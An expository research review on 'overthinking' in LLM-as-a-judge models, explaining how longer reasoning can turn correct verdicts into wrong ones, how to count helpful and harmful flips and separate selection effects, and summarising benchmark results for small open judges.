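# Overthinking in AI judges: when longer reasoning makes verdicts worse

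## AI judges that reason before they decide

An AI judge is a language model that evaluates the output of another model. It reads a question and one or more answers, then marks an answer correct or incorrect, picks the better of two, or gives a score. Many judges now write out their reasoning before they decide, sometimes at a length of thousands of words, and on the whole this improves their verdicts. But a judge sometimes starts with the right verdict and reasons its way to a wrong one. It may find a fault that does not exist, or accept an answer that is fluent but wrong. Researchers use the term overthinking for reasoning that continues after it has stopped being useful. The term comes from research on models that solve problems, as does much of the evidence.

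### What judges are for

Before they turned to judges, developers had two ways to evaluate a model's writing. Human experts gave careful assessments, but they were expensive and not always consistent. Automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words that a text shares with a reference text, which is fast and repeatable but misses most of what makes a story or a set of instructions good. Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, present the judge as an attempt to combine the strengths of both. They define it as

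$$\mathcal{E} \leftarrow \mathcal{P}_{LLM}(x \oplus C)$$

where $x$ is the material under evaluation, $C$ is the context (instructions, criteria, any earlier conversation), $\oplus$ joins the two into one prompt, and the model $\mathcal{P}_{LLM}$ generates the evaluation $\mathcal{E}$ token by token, a token being a word or a piece of one. A verdict, in other words, is generated text like any other.

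AI judges are most familiar from benchmarks, where they mark free-text answers because a simple program often cannot. In *Thinking Inertia*, for example, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) needed to know how many model responses contained an actual step of inference. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the judge, and its labels matched those of five human annotators in 98.8% of cases on average.

Judges also supply training signals. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, receives a reward for each, and shifts towards the kind of answer that received more. A model whose verdicts or scores serve as that reward is called a reward model. Judges are also used for oversight, where they screen outputs that nobody has time to read, for instance to check whether an assistant properly refused a dangerous request. A wrong verdict on a benchmark changes a score, but in training it can teach another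 model to avoid the right answer.

Verdicts come in three formats. In pairwise judging, the judge sees two responses to the same question and picks the better one, or declares a tie if the prompt allows it. In pointwise judging, it sees a single response and either answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether a solution is correct, or gives a score, commonly from 1 to 5 or from 1 to 10. Gu and colleagues cite earlier work showing that models and people agree more closely on pairwise comparisons than on scores. This may be because two graders can agree that one response is better than another without agreeing on what a score of 7 means.

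Some judges also get a reference answer, so they can check whether a response matches it instead of working out for themselves whether the response is right. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), on a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, describes scoring responses with and without a reference during training. For some tasks, an older Qwen model compared each response with a reference, which allowed it to accept correct answers that a rigid rule would have rejected for their format. For open-ended requests with no reference, a reward model trained on human preferences scored the responses.

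A reference answer helps only a judge that can use it. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) gave small Qwen3 judges a reference answer written by a stronger model. With reasoning switched off, the accuracy of the judge with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) rose from 77% to 86% on reasoning questions. The accuracy of the smallest judge, with 0.6 billion parameters, fell from 64% to 57% on ordinary chat.

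### How a judge reasons, and how researchers control it

A judge without reasoning gives its verdict immediately after reading the prompt. A reasoning judge first writes a reasoning trace, closes it with a special marker, and then gives the verdict. The model generates each token from all the text before it, so the verdict depends partly on the trace. A calculation in the trace can therefore improve the verdict if it is correct or make it worse if it is not.

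Many recent models are hybrids that can answer with or without reasoning first. In Qwen3, a short flag in the prompt turns reasoning on or off, and a developer can also force it off by inserting an empty reasoning block, so that the model proceeds as if it had finished thinking. Researchers can therefore have the same model judge the same cases in both modes, and *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) does this on three judging benchmarks. When both modes reach the same verdict, reasoning has only used more computation. Any difference in accuracy comes from the cases where they disagree, and the reasoning judge can be wrong in some of those.

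Turning off a model's reasoning mode does not always stop it from reasoning. Lei and colleagues disabled the mode in one large model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and still found visible inference in 99.9% of its open-ended responses, because the model reasoned in its ordinary answer. The effect was weakest on yes-or-no questions and intermediate on multiple choice, which is the form most verdicts take. Judging experiments are probably less affected, but those that compare reasoning "on" with "off" may still be comparing more reasoning with less, rather than reasoning with none.

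The thinking budget, which is the maximum number of tokens the judge may spend on its trace, allows a setting between the two modes. When a Qwen3 model reaches the limit, the developer's software stops the trace and inserts a sentence telling the model that time is short and it must answer from its thinking so far. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, the ability to answer from unfinished thinking appeared after the model learned both modes, without anyone training it to do so.

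Small models sometimes need a limit on reasoning length to answer at all. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reasoning versions of two Qwen models with 4 billion parameters that never finished reasoning on a noticeable share of prompts and so scored close to zero. The testers imposed a cap of 32,000 tokens, a number they call arbitrary.

A budget also lets researchers see how a decision develops. *S1Arena-MM* (2026), a study of decisions about images and video, recorded one trace per question, cut it after 128, 256, 512 tokens and so on up to 2,048, closed it at each cut, and read off the answer the model would give there. In a judge, these answers are provisional verdicts, which show when the judge settled on a decision and whether that decision later changed. Results for "zero reasoning" can depend on how the reasoning is removed. For several models, accuracy was 2.0 to 6.4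 points lower with a reasoning prompt and an empty trace than with the reasoning mode properly off.

A model can use more computation on an answer by lengthening a single reasoning trace, by sampling several complete answers and putting them to a vote, or by searching over partial answers. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) distinguishes these three methods and warns against treating them as one "budget". In this report, overthinking concerns only the first method.

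Researchers need cases whose right verdict they already know to measure a judge's accuracy. RewardBench, a widely used set, consists of prompts with one preferred and one rejected response, and the judge scores a point when it picks the preferred one. Guessing scores 50%. Jayarao and colleagues showed their judges every pair in both orders because a response's position can sway the verdict. Their smallest judge scored 47% on the difficult chat questions even with reasoning on, no better than guessing.

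Benchmark accuracy is an average, so it can hide the verdicts that reasoning made worse. If reasoning corrects twelve wrong verdicts in a hundred but makes two right ones wrong, accuracy still rises by ten percentage points.

### A correct sum, marked wrong

An invented example shows how a judge's verdict can go from right to wrong. A model is asked to add 48 and 37 and answers 85, and a judge must decide whether that is correct. The judge begins well in its reasoning trace, adding 8 and 7 to get 15, writing 5 and carrying 1, then adding 4, 3 and 1 to get 8. The sum is 85, which matches the model's answer, so the judge's provisional verdict at this point is "correct".

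But the judge has budget left and keeps reasoning. It checks whether the response counted the carried 1 twice. It adds the tens again without the carry and gets 7, for a total of 75. The response now seems to be ten too high, so the judge attributes the difference to a carrying error and gives the final verdict "incorrect".

A harmful flip is a change from a right provisional verdict to a wrong final one. Here the judge invented a fault and called a correct answer wrong, which is a false rejection. If it had made its mistake first and caught it on a second pass, the same checking would have produced a helpful flip. If it had added the numbers three more times and got 85 each time, the extra reasoning would have been wasteful but harmless.

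Small changes to the case could produce other failures. If the response had answered 75 and confidently argued that the carry does not apply, the judge might have adopted that argument and passed a wrong answer (a false acceptance). If the judge had been scoring two correct solutions, one clear and one barely readable, it might have reasoned that both reach 85 and given both full marks, whereas scores based on a quick impression would have reflected the difference in clarity.

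### Where the word "overthinking" comes from

Early research on overthinking was about wasted tokens. *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, late 2024) examined the first open models built to reason at length like OpenAI's o1. When asked for 2 plus 3, one of them, QwQ-32B-Preview, produced 13 successive solutions in 901 tokens. The first solution was correct and took 39 tokens. Later ones checked the result by subtraction, in binary and in Roman numerals. On this question, the reasoning models used on average 1,953% more tokens than conventional models to reach the same answer.

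Chen and colleagues then measured the waste on three sets of mathematics problems. Among the responses that contained a correct answer, the first solution was already correct more than 92% of the time. They defined an outcome efficiency,

$$E = \frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{f_1}{t_1} + \frac{f_2}{t_2} + \dots + \frac{f_n}{t_n}\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of problems, $t_i$ is the length of response $i$ in tokens, and $f_i$ is how many of those tokens the model needed to reach its first correct answer, or 0 if it never reached one. For 2 plus 3 the ratio is 39/901, or 4.3%. The models did not pay for this in accuracy: on elementary-school problems QwQ scored 96.9% with 742 tokens per answer, against 95.6% with 166 tokens for a conventional Llama model. The formula could hardly have revealed such a price anyway. A response that finds the right answer and then drops it still earns credit for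 having found it.

A few weeks later, *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025) named the opposite fault "underthinking". On hard mathematics problems, models abandon promising lines of reasoning too early, and they switch approaches more often in wrong responses. Those responses are also long, so a long trace can be a symptom of failure rather than its cause.

The term "overthinking" later came to cover lost accuracy as well. In *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts*, Zhang, Mohananey and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to simple questions with and without reasoning. Reasoning was five to twenty times slower, mostly for little or no gain, though it raised their largest model's accuracy from 75% to 92% on grade-school word problems. The paper describes giving up a correct answer for a wrong one as the worst form of overthinking. A survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), *Towards a Mechanistic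 Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, lists overthinking among the failures of these models and defines it by degraded performance.

The best-known demonstration of that kind of loss is *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, July 2025). The researchers, largely from the AI company Anthropic and its fellowship programme, set out to build tasks on which accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer. They varied length in two ways. In the controlled setup, they used budgets stated in the prompt to ask the model for more or less reasoning. In the natural setup, they let the model choose the length, sampled five responses per question, ranked them from shortest to longest, and compared accuracy across the ranks. Every question contributes to every rank, so the longest responses do not come disproportionately from hard questions. The natural setup still cannot prove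 that length caused the errors, since going wrong may itself make a response longer.

The simplest task was to count two objects, such as an apple and an orange, in a prompt that also contained irrelevant statements about probability. The answer was always 2. Claude Opus 4's accuracy started close to 100% and fell to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning traces grew longer. With five distracting statements and no set reasoning length, DeepSeek R1's accuracy dropped from 70% on its shortest responses to 30% on its longest. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 stayed fairly steady. In the traces, models started with the distracting detail, considered the simple answer, and then returned to the detail.

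In a second task, models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. When Opus 4 reasoned longer, it gave less weight to hours of study, the best predictor, and more to sleep and stress. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt largely corrected this. On logic puzzles, all three models were less accurate in their longer responses when they chose how long to reason, but the results were mixed when reasoning length was controlled.

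Gema and colleagues found that longer reasoning did not lower accuracy on standard arithmetic benchmarks. On some of their own tasks, certain models improved with longer reasoning. For example, o3 did better when the distractors were pieces of program code. Most of the tasks were synthetic, and newer models have since replaced the ones they tested. The paper shows that longer reasoning can lower accuracy, but it does not estimate how often this happens in ordinary use.

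Later experiments suggest that distraction is one condition under which longer reasoning goes with lower accuracy. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) repeats the ranking by length on four other benchmarks. Without distractors, accuracy fell with length on two benchmarks and rose on the other two, but with distractors it fell on all four. Hu and colleagues also cite work in which models that reflected on their own answers mostly confirmed them and rarely changed the result.

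In all of these experiments, models solved problems themselves. A judge instead starts with someone else's answer, often with an argument attached, and that text may help or mislead it. Reasoning helps judges on average, by about ten points in the small models that Jayarao and colleagues tested. It is still unclear when reasoning doesn't help judges, and why.

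## What counts as harm from longer reasoning, and how to measure it

The statement that longer reasoning harms a judge can stand for five different claims:

- The judge spends tokens it does not need.
- Within one trace, the judge reaches a correct provisional verdict and then loses it.
- On the same cases, the judge is less accurate with its reasoning mode on than with it off.
- The judge's accuracy falls as its thinking budget grows.
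- The judge's long traces end in wrong verdicts more often than its short ones.

Researchers often treat these claims as one, although they need different evidence and only some would show that reasoning caused the harm. Most methods for telling them apart come from work on models that solve problems. The same logic applies to judges, though the numerical results may differ.

### Which claims show that reasoning caused the harm

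Wasted tokens cost time and money but leave the verdict alone. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, separate this waste from real losses. They studied models that answer questions about images, and they read off a provisional answer before each trace began and after every step in it. They call overthinking "verbose" where it is merely wasteful and "harmful" where the final answer is wrong despite an earlier correct one, and they measure the rate of the harmful kind as

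$$H = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[\tau_j < \infty \text{ and } z_j = 0\right]$$

where $n$ is the number of questions, $\tau_j$ is the first step at which the answer to question $j$ was correct (infinite if it never was), and $z_j$ is 1 if the final answer was correct and 0 if not.

This rate counts correct answers that the judge later abandons, but not wrong answers that it later fixes. It also includes answers that were correct only by luck. If a judge tosses a coin between "correct" and "incorrect" at each of eight checkpoints and once more at the end, it will be right at least once along the way in 255 cases out of 256, and wrong at the end in half of all cases. Its $H$ would be almost 50%, though its accuracy never changed. Caldarella and colleagues partly answer this objection, because their rate was higher on free-form questions (0.24) than on multiple choice (0.11), and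 guessing should produce the opposite. But most judges choose between only two verdicts, where lucky early hits are most common.

The same caution applies to the accuracy a model would have if it always stopped at its first correct answer. On one benchmark, this would have raised the accuracy of the model MM-Eureka from 76.4% to 86.0%. The 9.6-point difference is $H$, and nobody can achieve that gain without knowing the right answers in advance.

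Comparing reasoning "on" with reasoning "off" is stronger evidence, because the researcher sets the condition and the same cases appear in both. If nothing else differs, reasoning caused the average difference. Comparing several token budgets is equally strong evidence if every case counts at every budget. *When More Thinking Hurts* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison with budgets from 500 to 16,000 tokens, closing the trace when it reached the budget and adding "Wait" when the model tried to finish early. On 60 competition mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model's accuracy rose from 28.2% at 500 tokens to 55.8% at 12,000, then fell to 54.9% at 16,000. The paper reports the final drop as statistically significant, but 0.9 points on 60 problems is about half a problem. "Wait" may also prompt the model to doubt its answer, in which case the experiment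 measures the effect of that prompt as well as length.

It is easy to show that long traces are wrong more often, but this is the weakest evidence that length causes errors, because hard questions make models both write more and fail more. For example, *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) reports strong negative correlations between length and accuracy but leaves open whether length introduces errors or merely reflects difficulty. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that models used up to 2.9 times as many tokens on harder questions, but that within each band of difficulty their correct answers were typically shorter than their incorrect ones.

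Comparing several responses to the same question, as Gema and colleagues did, controls for difficulty. *ShorterBetter* (2025) does this with ten responses to each of 150 mathematics problems, leaving out problems that a model always or never solved. Wrong responses were on average 5,541 tokens longer than correct ones in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and 5,910 tokens longer in one with 7 billion. Here too, the errors may have made the responses longer. In *To Think or Not to Think* (2026), length made little difference on questions that the model nearly always or almost never solved. On the questions in between, accuracy was highest at or slightly below the average length of a correct response, and lower when responses were shorter or longer than that.

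### Counting flips

Whether reasoning raises or lowers accuracy depends on the balance of helpful and harmful flips. Let $p$ be the share of cases on which the judge's first verdict is right, $r$ the share of wrong first verdicts that reasoning repairs, and $d$ the share of right ones that it loses. After reasoning, the judge is right on the $p(1-d)$ it kept and the $(1-p)r$ it repaired. Subtracting the original $p$ leaves the net change:

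$$\Delta = (1-p)\,r - p\,d$$

Suppose a judge gets 900 of 1,000 cases right at first. If reasoning then changes 5% of the right verdicts to wrong and 30% of the wrong verdicts to right, the judge loses 45 right verdicts and gains 30, so its accuracy falls by 1.5 percentage points. Accuracy falls even though reasoning is six times as likely to correct a wrong verdict as to overturn a right one, because the judge started with nine times as many right verdicts as wrong ones.

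Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, worked out this accounting for models that revise their own answers. They asked each model every question twice and compared the two answers. On grade-school mathematics, GPT-4 Turbo changed 3.2% of its right answers to wrong ones and corrected 23.9% of its wrong ones, and its accuracy fell from 93.6% to 92.1%. Llama3-8B-Instruct changed 8.3% of its right answers to wrong ones, but it corrected 44.9% of its wrong ones and had many more of them to correct, so its accuracy rose from 71.0% to 78.1%. These models are old, but the arithmetic applies to any pair of first and final verdicts.

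The two rates also depend on the prompt. On yes-or-no questions, Yang and colleagues tried a prompt that encouraged Llama3-8B-Instruct to look for errors instead of one that simply repeated the question. The model corrected 62.3% of its wrong answers, up from 29.8%, but it also abandoned 45.4% of its right answers, up from 14.0%. Since about 62% of its first answers were right, the formula gives a net loss of nearly 5 points, compared with a gain of 2.5 from simply repeating the question. AI judges are often instructed to look for errors too.

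*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) extends the accounting to many rounds of revision by assuming that $r$ and $d$ stay constant. Accuracy then moves towards $r/(r+d)$ wherever it started. In the example above, that is about 86%, which is also the break-even accuracy, so repeated revision would raise the accuracy of a judge that began at 70% and lower that of one that began at 95%. The paper reports that the rates stayed constant in its tests. This would need checking for a judge, because wrong verdicts that survive several rounds are probably harder to repair than the rest.

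Benchmarks usually report only the net change. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested small open models as judges of other models' solutions, with a reference answer provided. Thirteen of them judged every case twice, once with 10 tokens for a one-word verdict and once with up to 8,192 tokens to reason first. Qwen3-8B scored 88.96% with the quick verdict and 87.43% with the reasoned one. In every 100 cases, reasoning could have made about 1.5 correct verdicts wrong and corrected none, or made about 12.6 correct verdicts wrong and corrected all 11 that were wrong before. The remedies would differ, because in the second case it would be well worth letting the judge reason if someone could prevent the new errors.

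Counting flips can also expose inconsistent results. Between two budgets, helpful flips minus harmful flips must equal the change in the number of correct answers. *When More Thinking Hurts* lists 43 helpful and 61 harmful flips between 8,000 and 16,000 tokens, so accuracy should have fallen. But the paper also reports that accuracy rose from 53.8% to 54.9% for the same model and benchmark. The flip counts and accuracy figures cannot both be right for the same set of answers, so the paper's estimate that harmful flips overtake helpful ones at around 7,000 tokens rests on doubtful counts.

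Even accurate counts may be too small to support a conclusion. If harmful and helpful flips were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 45 to 30 would occur by chance about one time in ten, so a judging set of 1,000 cases is barely large enough to detect a loss of 1.5 points.

### Stopping now or carrying on

Flip rates describe a whole set of cases, but deciding whether a judge should stop at a given point in a trace requires comparing two probabilities at that point. Stop-now accuracy is the probability that the judge's provisional verdict is right. Final accuracy is the probability that its verdict will be right if it continues to the end. Stopping improves accuracy only when stop-now accuracy is higher.

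Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) make this comparison for models solving math problems in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*. They call stop-now accuracy the "commitment" and final accuracy the "verdict", though "verdict" already has another meaning for judges. They point out that many tools for monitoring a reasoning model estimate only final accuracy. Such a tool uses a half-finished trace to forecast whether the final answer will be correct, but even an accurate forecast doesn't show when to stop.

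Suppose a judge is halfway through two traces, each with a 50% chance of ending in the right verdict. In the first, it has worked out the correct result but has begun to question it, and its provisional verdict has a 75% chance of being right. In the second, it still favours a fluent but wrong answer that it has not yet checked, and its provisional verdict has only a 25% chance of being right. Although the forecast for the final verdict is the same in both traces, stopping now would raise the chance of a correct verdict by 25 points in the first and lower it by 25 points in the second.

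Following the forecast as the trace grows does not solve the problem. Let $Y$ be 1 if the final verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $F_t$ be the final accuracy given all the text up to step $t$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[F_{t+1} \mid \text{text up to } t] = F_t$$

A perfect forecast of whether the judge's final verdict will be correct already averages over everything the judge might write next, including the chance that it argues itself out of a correct verdict. If anyone could predict that the forecast was about to fall, it should already have been lower, a property that makes the forecast what mathematicians call a martingale. A steady forecast is therefore not evidence that further reasoning is harmless.

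Stop-now accuracy, $S_t$, can drift in a predictable direction. Let $b_t$ be the change in $S_t$ that one would expect over the next step. At the end of the trace, the provisional verdict and the final verdict are the same thing, so adding up all the expected changes from step $t$ onwards gives

$$F_t - S_t = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{s \ge t} b_s \,\middle|\, \text{text up to } t\right]$$

Final accuracy minus the accuracy of stopping now is the total improvement still to come. If it is negative, the judge should stop. One step that lowers accuracy is not a reason to stop if later steps are likely to make up for it. A developer who also cares about cost can subtract the price of the remaining tokens, and may then prefer to stop even when continuing would make the judge slightly more accurate.

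To estimate the gap, researchers can cut a trace at a chosen point, read off the answer, and then let the model continue several times from the same text. Zhou, Rong and Lin did this at 379 points where a small model held a correct answer, and continuing lowered accuracy by 3.6 points on average. They chose the points without looking at how the original traces had ended. Choosing only traces that ended wrong would have overstated the usual loss. Because the model held a correct answer at every point, the figure measures only losses, like $d$ in the flip formula. The full value of continuing also depends on points where the current answer is wrong, and when a judge is in use, it isn't known whether its current answer is correct.

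### How accuracy can appear to fall when no verdict gets worse

Many graphs of accuracy against reasoning length average over the traces still running at each length. This creates a selection effect, because easy cases tend to finish early and correctly, leaving mostly hard ones in the average at long lengths.

Suppose a judge reasons for 1,000 tokens on each of 100 cases. It finishes 60 of them there, with 95% accuracy. On the other 40, its provisional verdicts are 60% accurate at 1,000 tokens and 65% accurate by 2,000.

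| Cases | Right at 1,000 tokens | Right at 2,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 60 that finish at 1,000 tokens | 57 | 57 (already final) |
| 40 that continue | 24 | 26 |
| All 100 | 81 | 83 |

The graph would show 81% accuracy at 1,000 tokens, based on all 100 cases, and 65% at 2,000 tokens, based on only 40. Accuracy on the graph drops by 16 points, even though it improved on those 40 cases and the judge got two more verdicts right overall.

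Zhou, Rong and Lin split any such change exactly into its two parts. Let $A(T)$ be 1 if the provisional verdict at $T$ tokens is right and 0 if it is wrong, let $\tau$ be the length of the trace, and let $M(T)$ be the average of $A(T)$ over traces that reach $T$. For a later budget $T'$, take $M(T') - M(T)$, then add and subtract the accuracy that the surviving traces already had at $T$:

$$M(T') - M(T) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[A(T') - A(T) \mid \tau \ge T']}_{\text{change within the same cases}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[A(T) \mid \tau \ge T'] - \mathbb{E}[A(T) \mid \tau \ge T]}_{\text{selection effect}}$$

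In the example, the change within the same cases is 65 − 60 = +5 points and the selection effect is 60 − 81 = −21 points, for a total of −16. Only the change within the same cases measures how reasoning affected the verdicts, and it equals helpful flips minus harmful ones. In the paper's tests, the selection effect accounted for every fall in accuracy among unfinished traces.

A researcher can avoid the problem by keeping finished cases in the average with their final verdicts, as in the bottom row of the table. Sorting traces by their natural length does not avoid it. *When More Thinking Hurts* defends its forced budgets by showing that accuracy also fell, from 54.2% to 47.3%, across groups of increasingly long traces that the model had extended on its own. But the longer groups may have contained harder problems, which could explain the drop.

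### Other reasons why two conditions may differ

Even when the short and long conditions use the same cases, they may differ in more than the amount of reasoning, often because the prompt changes. In *SLMJury*, the prompt for quick verdicts tells the judge to look only at the final answer, while the prompt for reasoned verdicts asks it to work step by step. A judge that does worse in the long condition may have been distracted by the solution's working, which the short prompt told it to ignore. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) removed reasoning by forbidding the judge to give any explanation, and then measured how consistent its verdicts were. On difficult comparisons, weaker judges such as Qwen3-30B became much less consistent, while DeepSeek-V3 held steady or improved. This design also makes it hard to separate the effect of less reasoning from the effect of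 the prompt, which here bans explanations.

Sampling settings can also differ between conditions. Laddha and colleagues ran quick verdicts at temperature 0, where the model always picks its most likely next token. Models with a built-in reasoning mode ran at 0.6 when they reasoned, which makes the choice partly random. Some verdicts will then change between conditions by chance alone, and running the long condition twice would show how many.

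Unfinished or unreadable verdicts can be counted as wrong. *SLMJury* counts a verdict as an error if its software cannot extract it. For the smallest Qwen3 judge, the share of readable verdicts fell from 98.1% at 10 tokens to 95.3% at 8,192, while for the smallest Llama judge it rose from 94.0% to 97.4%. These shifts of about three points are as large as many of the accuracy differences being studied. For the best judges, however, nearly every verdict was readable in both conditions.

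The problem can be much larger when traces run out of tokens. In an early version of their experiment, Zhou, Rong and Lin took 12 traces that had reached a correct answer but not ended with it, and restarted each from that answer. Only 16% of the new continuations ended with a correct answer, but 76% reached the token limit without giving an answer. In a later version, which also used a different budget, they forced an answer at the limit, and about half were correct.

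A provisional verdict depends partly on the instruction used to extract it. When the same researchers closed 160 unfinished traces without asking for an answer, 69% produced none, mostly because the model went back to reasoning. Where the model answered both with and without the instruction, the two answers were either both correct or both incorrect 86% of the time. More frequent checks can also raise the number of traces found to lose an early correct answer, but never lower it. Among 240 traces, the researchers found 5 such losses when they checked every 512 tokens and 7 when they checked every 256.

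Finally, the labels that define the right verdict contain errors. A program labels the solutions in *SLMJury* by extracting the final answer and comparing it with the reference. If it cannot find an answer, it labels the solution incorrect, even if the solution is correct. If a judge hastily rejects a correct solution mislabelled this way, then accepts it after reading more carefully, the change will count as harmful although the judge corrected its own mistake. In the example with 900 right verdicts and 45 losses, 20 such cases would account for almost half the apparent harm.

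Uncertain labels can hide a real effect or create a false one. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compares the same judges at default and low reasoning effort and finds almost equal accuracy, 96.5% at default and 96.4% at low. About four in five of their errors fell on cases with ambiguous labels, where effort made no clear difference. More reasoning did help a little where near-agreement about the label made the right verdict reasonably certain. On those cases, the judges made 119 errors at default effort and 144 at low effort.

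### What an experiment on judges should record

A sound experiment would give the judge the same prompt and sampling settings throughout and change only how much it may reason. For every case, it would record the verdict with no reasoning, the provisional verdict at fixed intervals along the trace, and the final verdict when the judge stops by itself. Testing only two amounts of reasoning is not enough to show where a loss begins. Laddha and colleagues suggest adding budgets of 64, 256, 1,024 and 4,096 tokens to find out whether accuracy changes gradually or all at once.

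Each case needs several independent traces, since a single harmful flip may be due to chance. The researchers would also have the judge continue several times from the same partial trace, at points chosen before seeing the outcome, including points where its provisional verdict is wrong. They could then compare the accuracy of stopping at each point with the final accuracy. They would keep finished traces in every average and report traces that hit the limit or gave no readable verdict in a separate column, rather than count them as errors.

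In pointwise judging, the experiment should report accuracy on correct and incorrect responses separately. A judge that grows stricter as it reasons will do better on incorrect responses and worse on correct ones, so its overall accuracy will depend on the share of each in the test set. In pairwise judging, each pair should appear in both orders. People who do not know the judge's verdicts should recheck the labels of cases with harmful flips, along with an equal number of cases where the verdict never changed. Checking only the harmful flips would remove label errors that make longer reasoning look worse but leave those that make it look better.

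## How often reasoning lowers a judge's accuracy

Three studies run the same judges on the same cases, once with reasoning and once without. They compare only final verdicts, so they can show that reasoning lowered a judge's accuracy but not where in the trace the judge abandoned a correct verdict. All three test open models with 14 billion parameters or fewer as judges rather than as problem solvers.

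### Choosing the better of two responses

The results most favorable to reasoning come from Jayarao and colleagues, who tested Qwen3 judges with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on RewardBench. Each judge was given the same prompt with and without reasoning, at temperatures of 0.6 and 0.7 respectively, as Qwen recommends. RewardBench sorts its pairs of responses into ordinary chat, difficult chat, safety (mainly whether a response rightly refuses a request) and reasoning (mathematics and code).

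Reasoning didn't lower any judge's accuracy in any of the four categories. Averaged over the categories, it raised accuracy by 10.1 points for the smallest judge, 10.3 for the middle one and 10.5 for the largest, but the gains were very uneven. Almost nine tenths of the largest judge's average gain came from difficult chat, where its accuracy rose from 60.1% to 78.8%, and the reasoning category, where it rose from 77.1% to 96.1%. On ordinary chat, its accuracy started at 95.1% and rose by one point. On safety, the middle judge's accuracy rose from 71.6% to 71.7%.

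For safety, a better prompt helped more than reasoning did. Jayarao and colleagues gave the judges a rubric, a short list of criteria that includes, among other things, what a proper refusal looks like. Without reasoning, the rubric raised the largest judge's accuracy from 84.2% to 95.3%, while reasoning raised it only to 87.7%. The mid-sized judge gained 13 points from the rubric, but the smallest lost 4. The researchers say the rubric helps because safety verdicts depend on applying a specific policy, which the rubric provides.

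The study measured computation by counting the arithmetic operations each judge performed. For the largest judge, reasoning took 1.8 times as many operations as an immediate verdict, averaged over the categories, and 2.5 times as many on reasoning questions. For the smallest judge, it took 4.3 times as many on reasoning questions. Putting seven worked examples in the largest judge's prompt instead took about eight times as many operations as the plain prompt and raised accuracy by only 4.5 points.

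Even in these favourable results, the judge sometimes did worse with reasoning. Jayarao and colleagues compared the two modes case by case, and their figures match the largest judge closely in three of the four categories:

| Category | Right in both modes | Right only without reasoning | Right only with reasoning | Wrong in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 93.4% | 1.8% | 2.7% | 2.1% |
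| Difficult chat | 56.3% | 4.0% | 22.5% | 17.3% |
| Safety | 81.5% | 2.7% | 6.2% | 9.6% |
| Reasoning | 79.9% | 1.7% | 16.6% | 1.9% |

Depending on the category, the judge was right without reasoning but wrong with it in 1.7 to 4.0 of every 100 cases. Some of these losses are probably due to chance, because both modes sample their words at random. The row for the reasoning category implies an accuracy of 81.6% without reasoning, but the main results give 77.1%, so reasoning raised accuracy in that category by either 15 or 19 points.

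The two chat categories show why the net gain varies so much. Reasoning corrected about 56% of the judge's wrong verdicts in both, but the judge started with 40 wrong verdicts in every 100 on difficult chat and fewer than 5 on ordinary chat. On ordinary chat, reasoning also made about 2% of the judge's right verdicts wrong. At those rates, reasoning would stop improving accuracy for a judge that started at about 97%, and this one started at 95%.

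On a random fifth of a translated RewardBench, covering 23 languages, the same judge's average accuracy rose from 75.6% to 84.5% with reasoning. Accuracy on difficult chat and reasoning questions rose in every language, while accuracy on ordinary chat rose in 10 languages and fell in 12. The largest fall was in simplified Chinese, from 96.3% to 85.2%, although the sample has few chat pairs in any one language.

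### Marking an answer against a reference

*SLMJury*, by Laddha and colleagues, reports much more frequent losses in accuracy, on a different task. Two models, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen and an 8-billion-parameter Llama, each answered 32,412 problems from eight benchmarks. Three cover mathematics and two cover school science. The other three, which the paper groups as general reasoning, test whether a model can complete a description of an everyday scene (HellaSwag), identify what an ambiguous pronoun refers to (WinoGrande), or avoid a popular misconception (TruthfulQA).

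Each of the 16 judges then marked all 64,824 solutions against the reference answer. Thirteen did this twice, once with a one-word verdict and once after reasoning. The other 3 always reason, so the comparison excludes them.

Six of the 13 judges were more accurate overall when they gave a one-word verdict than when they reasoned first. The most accurate judge, Microsoft's Phi-4, scored 89.55% with one-word verdicts and 87.17% with reasoning, which is about 1,540 fewer correct verdicts. Reasoning raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 77.45% to 86.62%, or about 5,940 more correct verdicts. In the Qwen3 family, larger judges generally benefited less from reasoning. It raised accuracy by 8.45 percentage points for the judge with 0.6 billion parameters, 1.85 for the one with 1.7 billion and 0.25 for the one with 4 billion, but lowered it by about 1.5 points for each of the two larger judges.

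One-word verdicts were more accurate than verdicts reached after reasoning in 43 of 104 comparisons, each of which tested one judge on one benchmark. Reasoning raised accuracy by more than five points in 35 comparisons and lowered it by more than five points in 7. Many of the large gains came from judges that could barely do the task without reasoning. The smallest Llama judge, for example, was right 43% of the time without reasoning, below the 50% expected from guessing.

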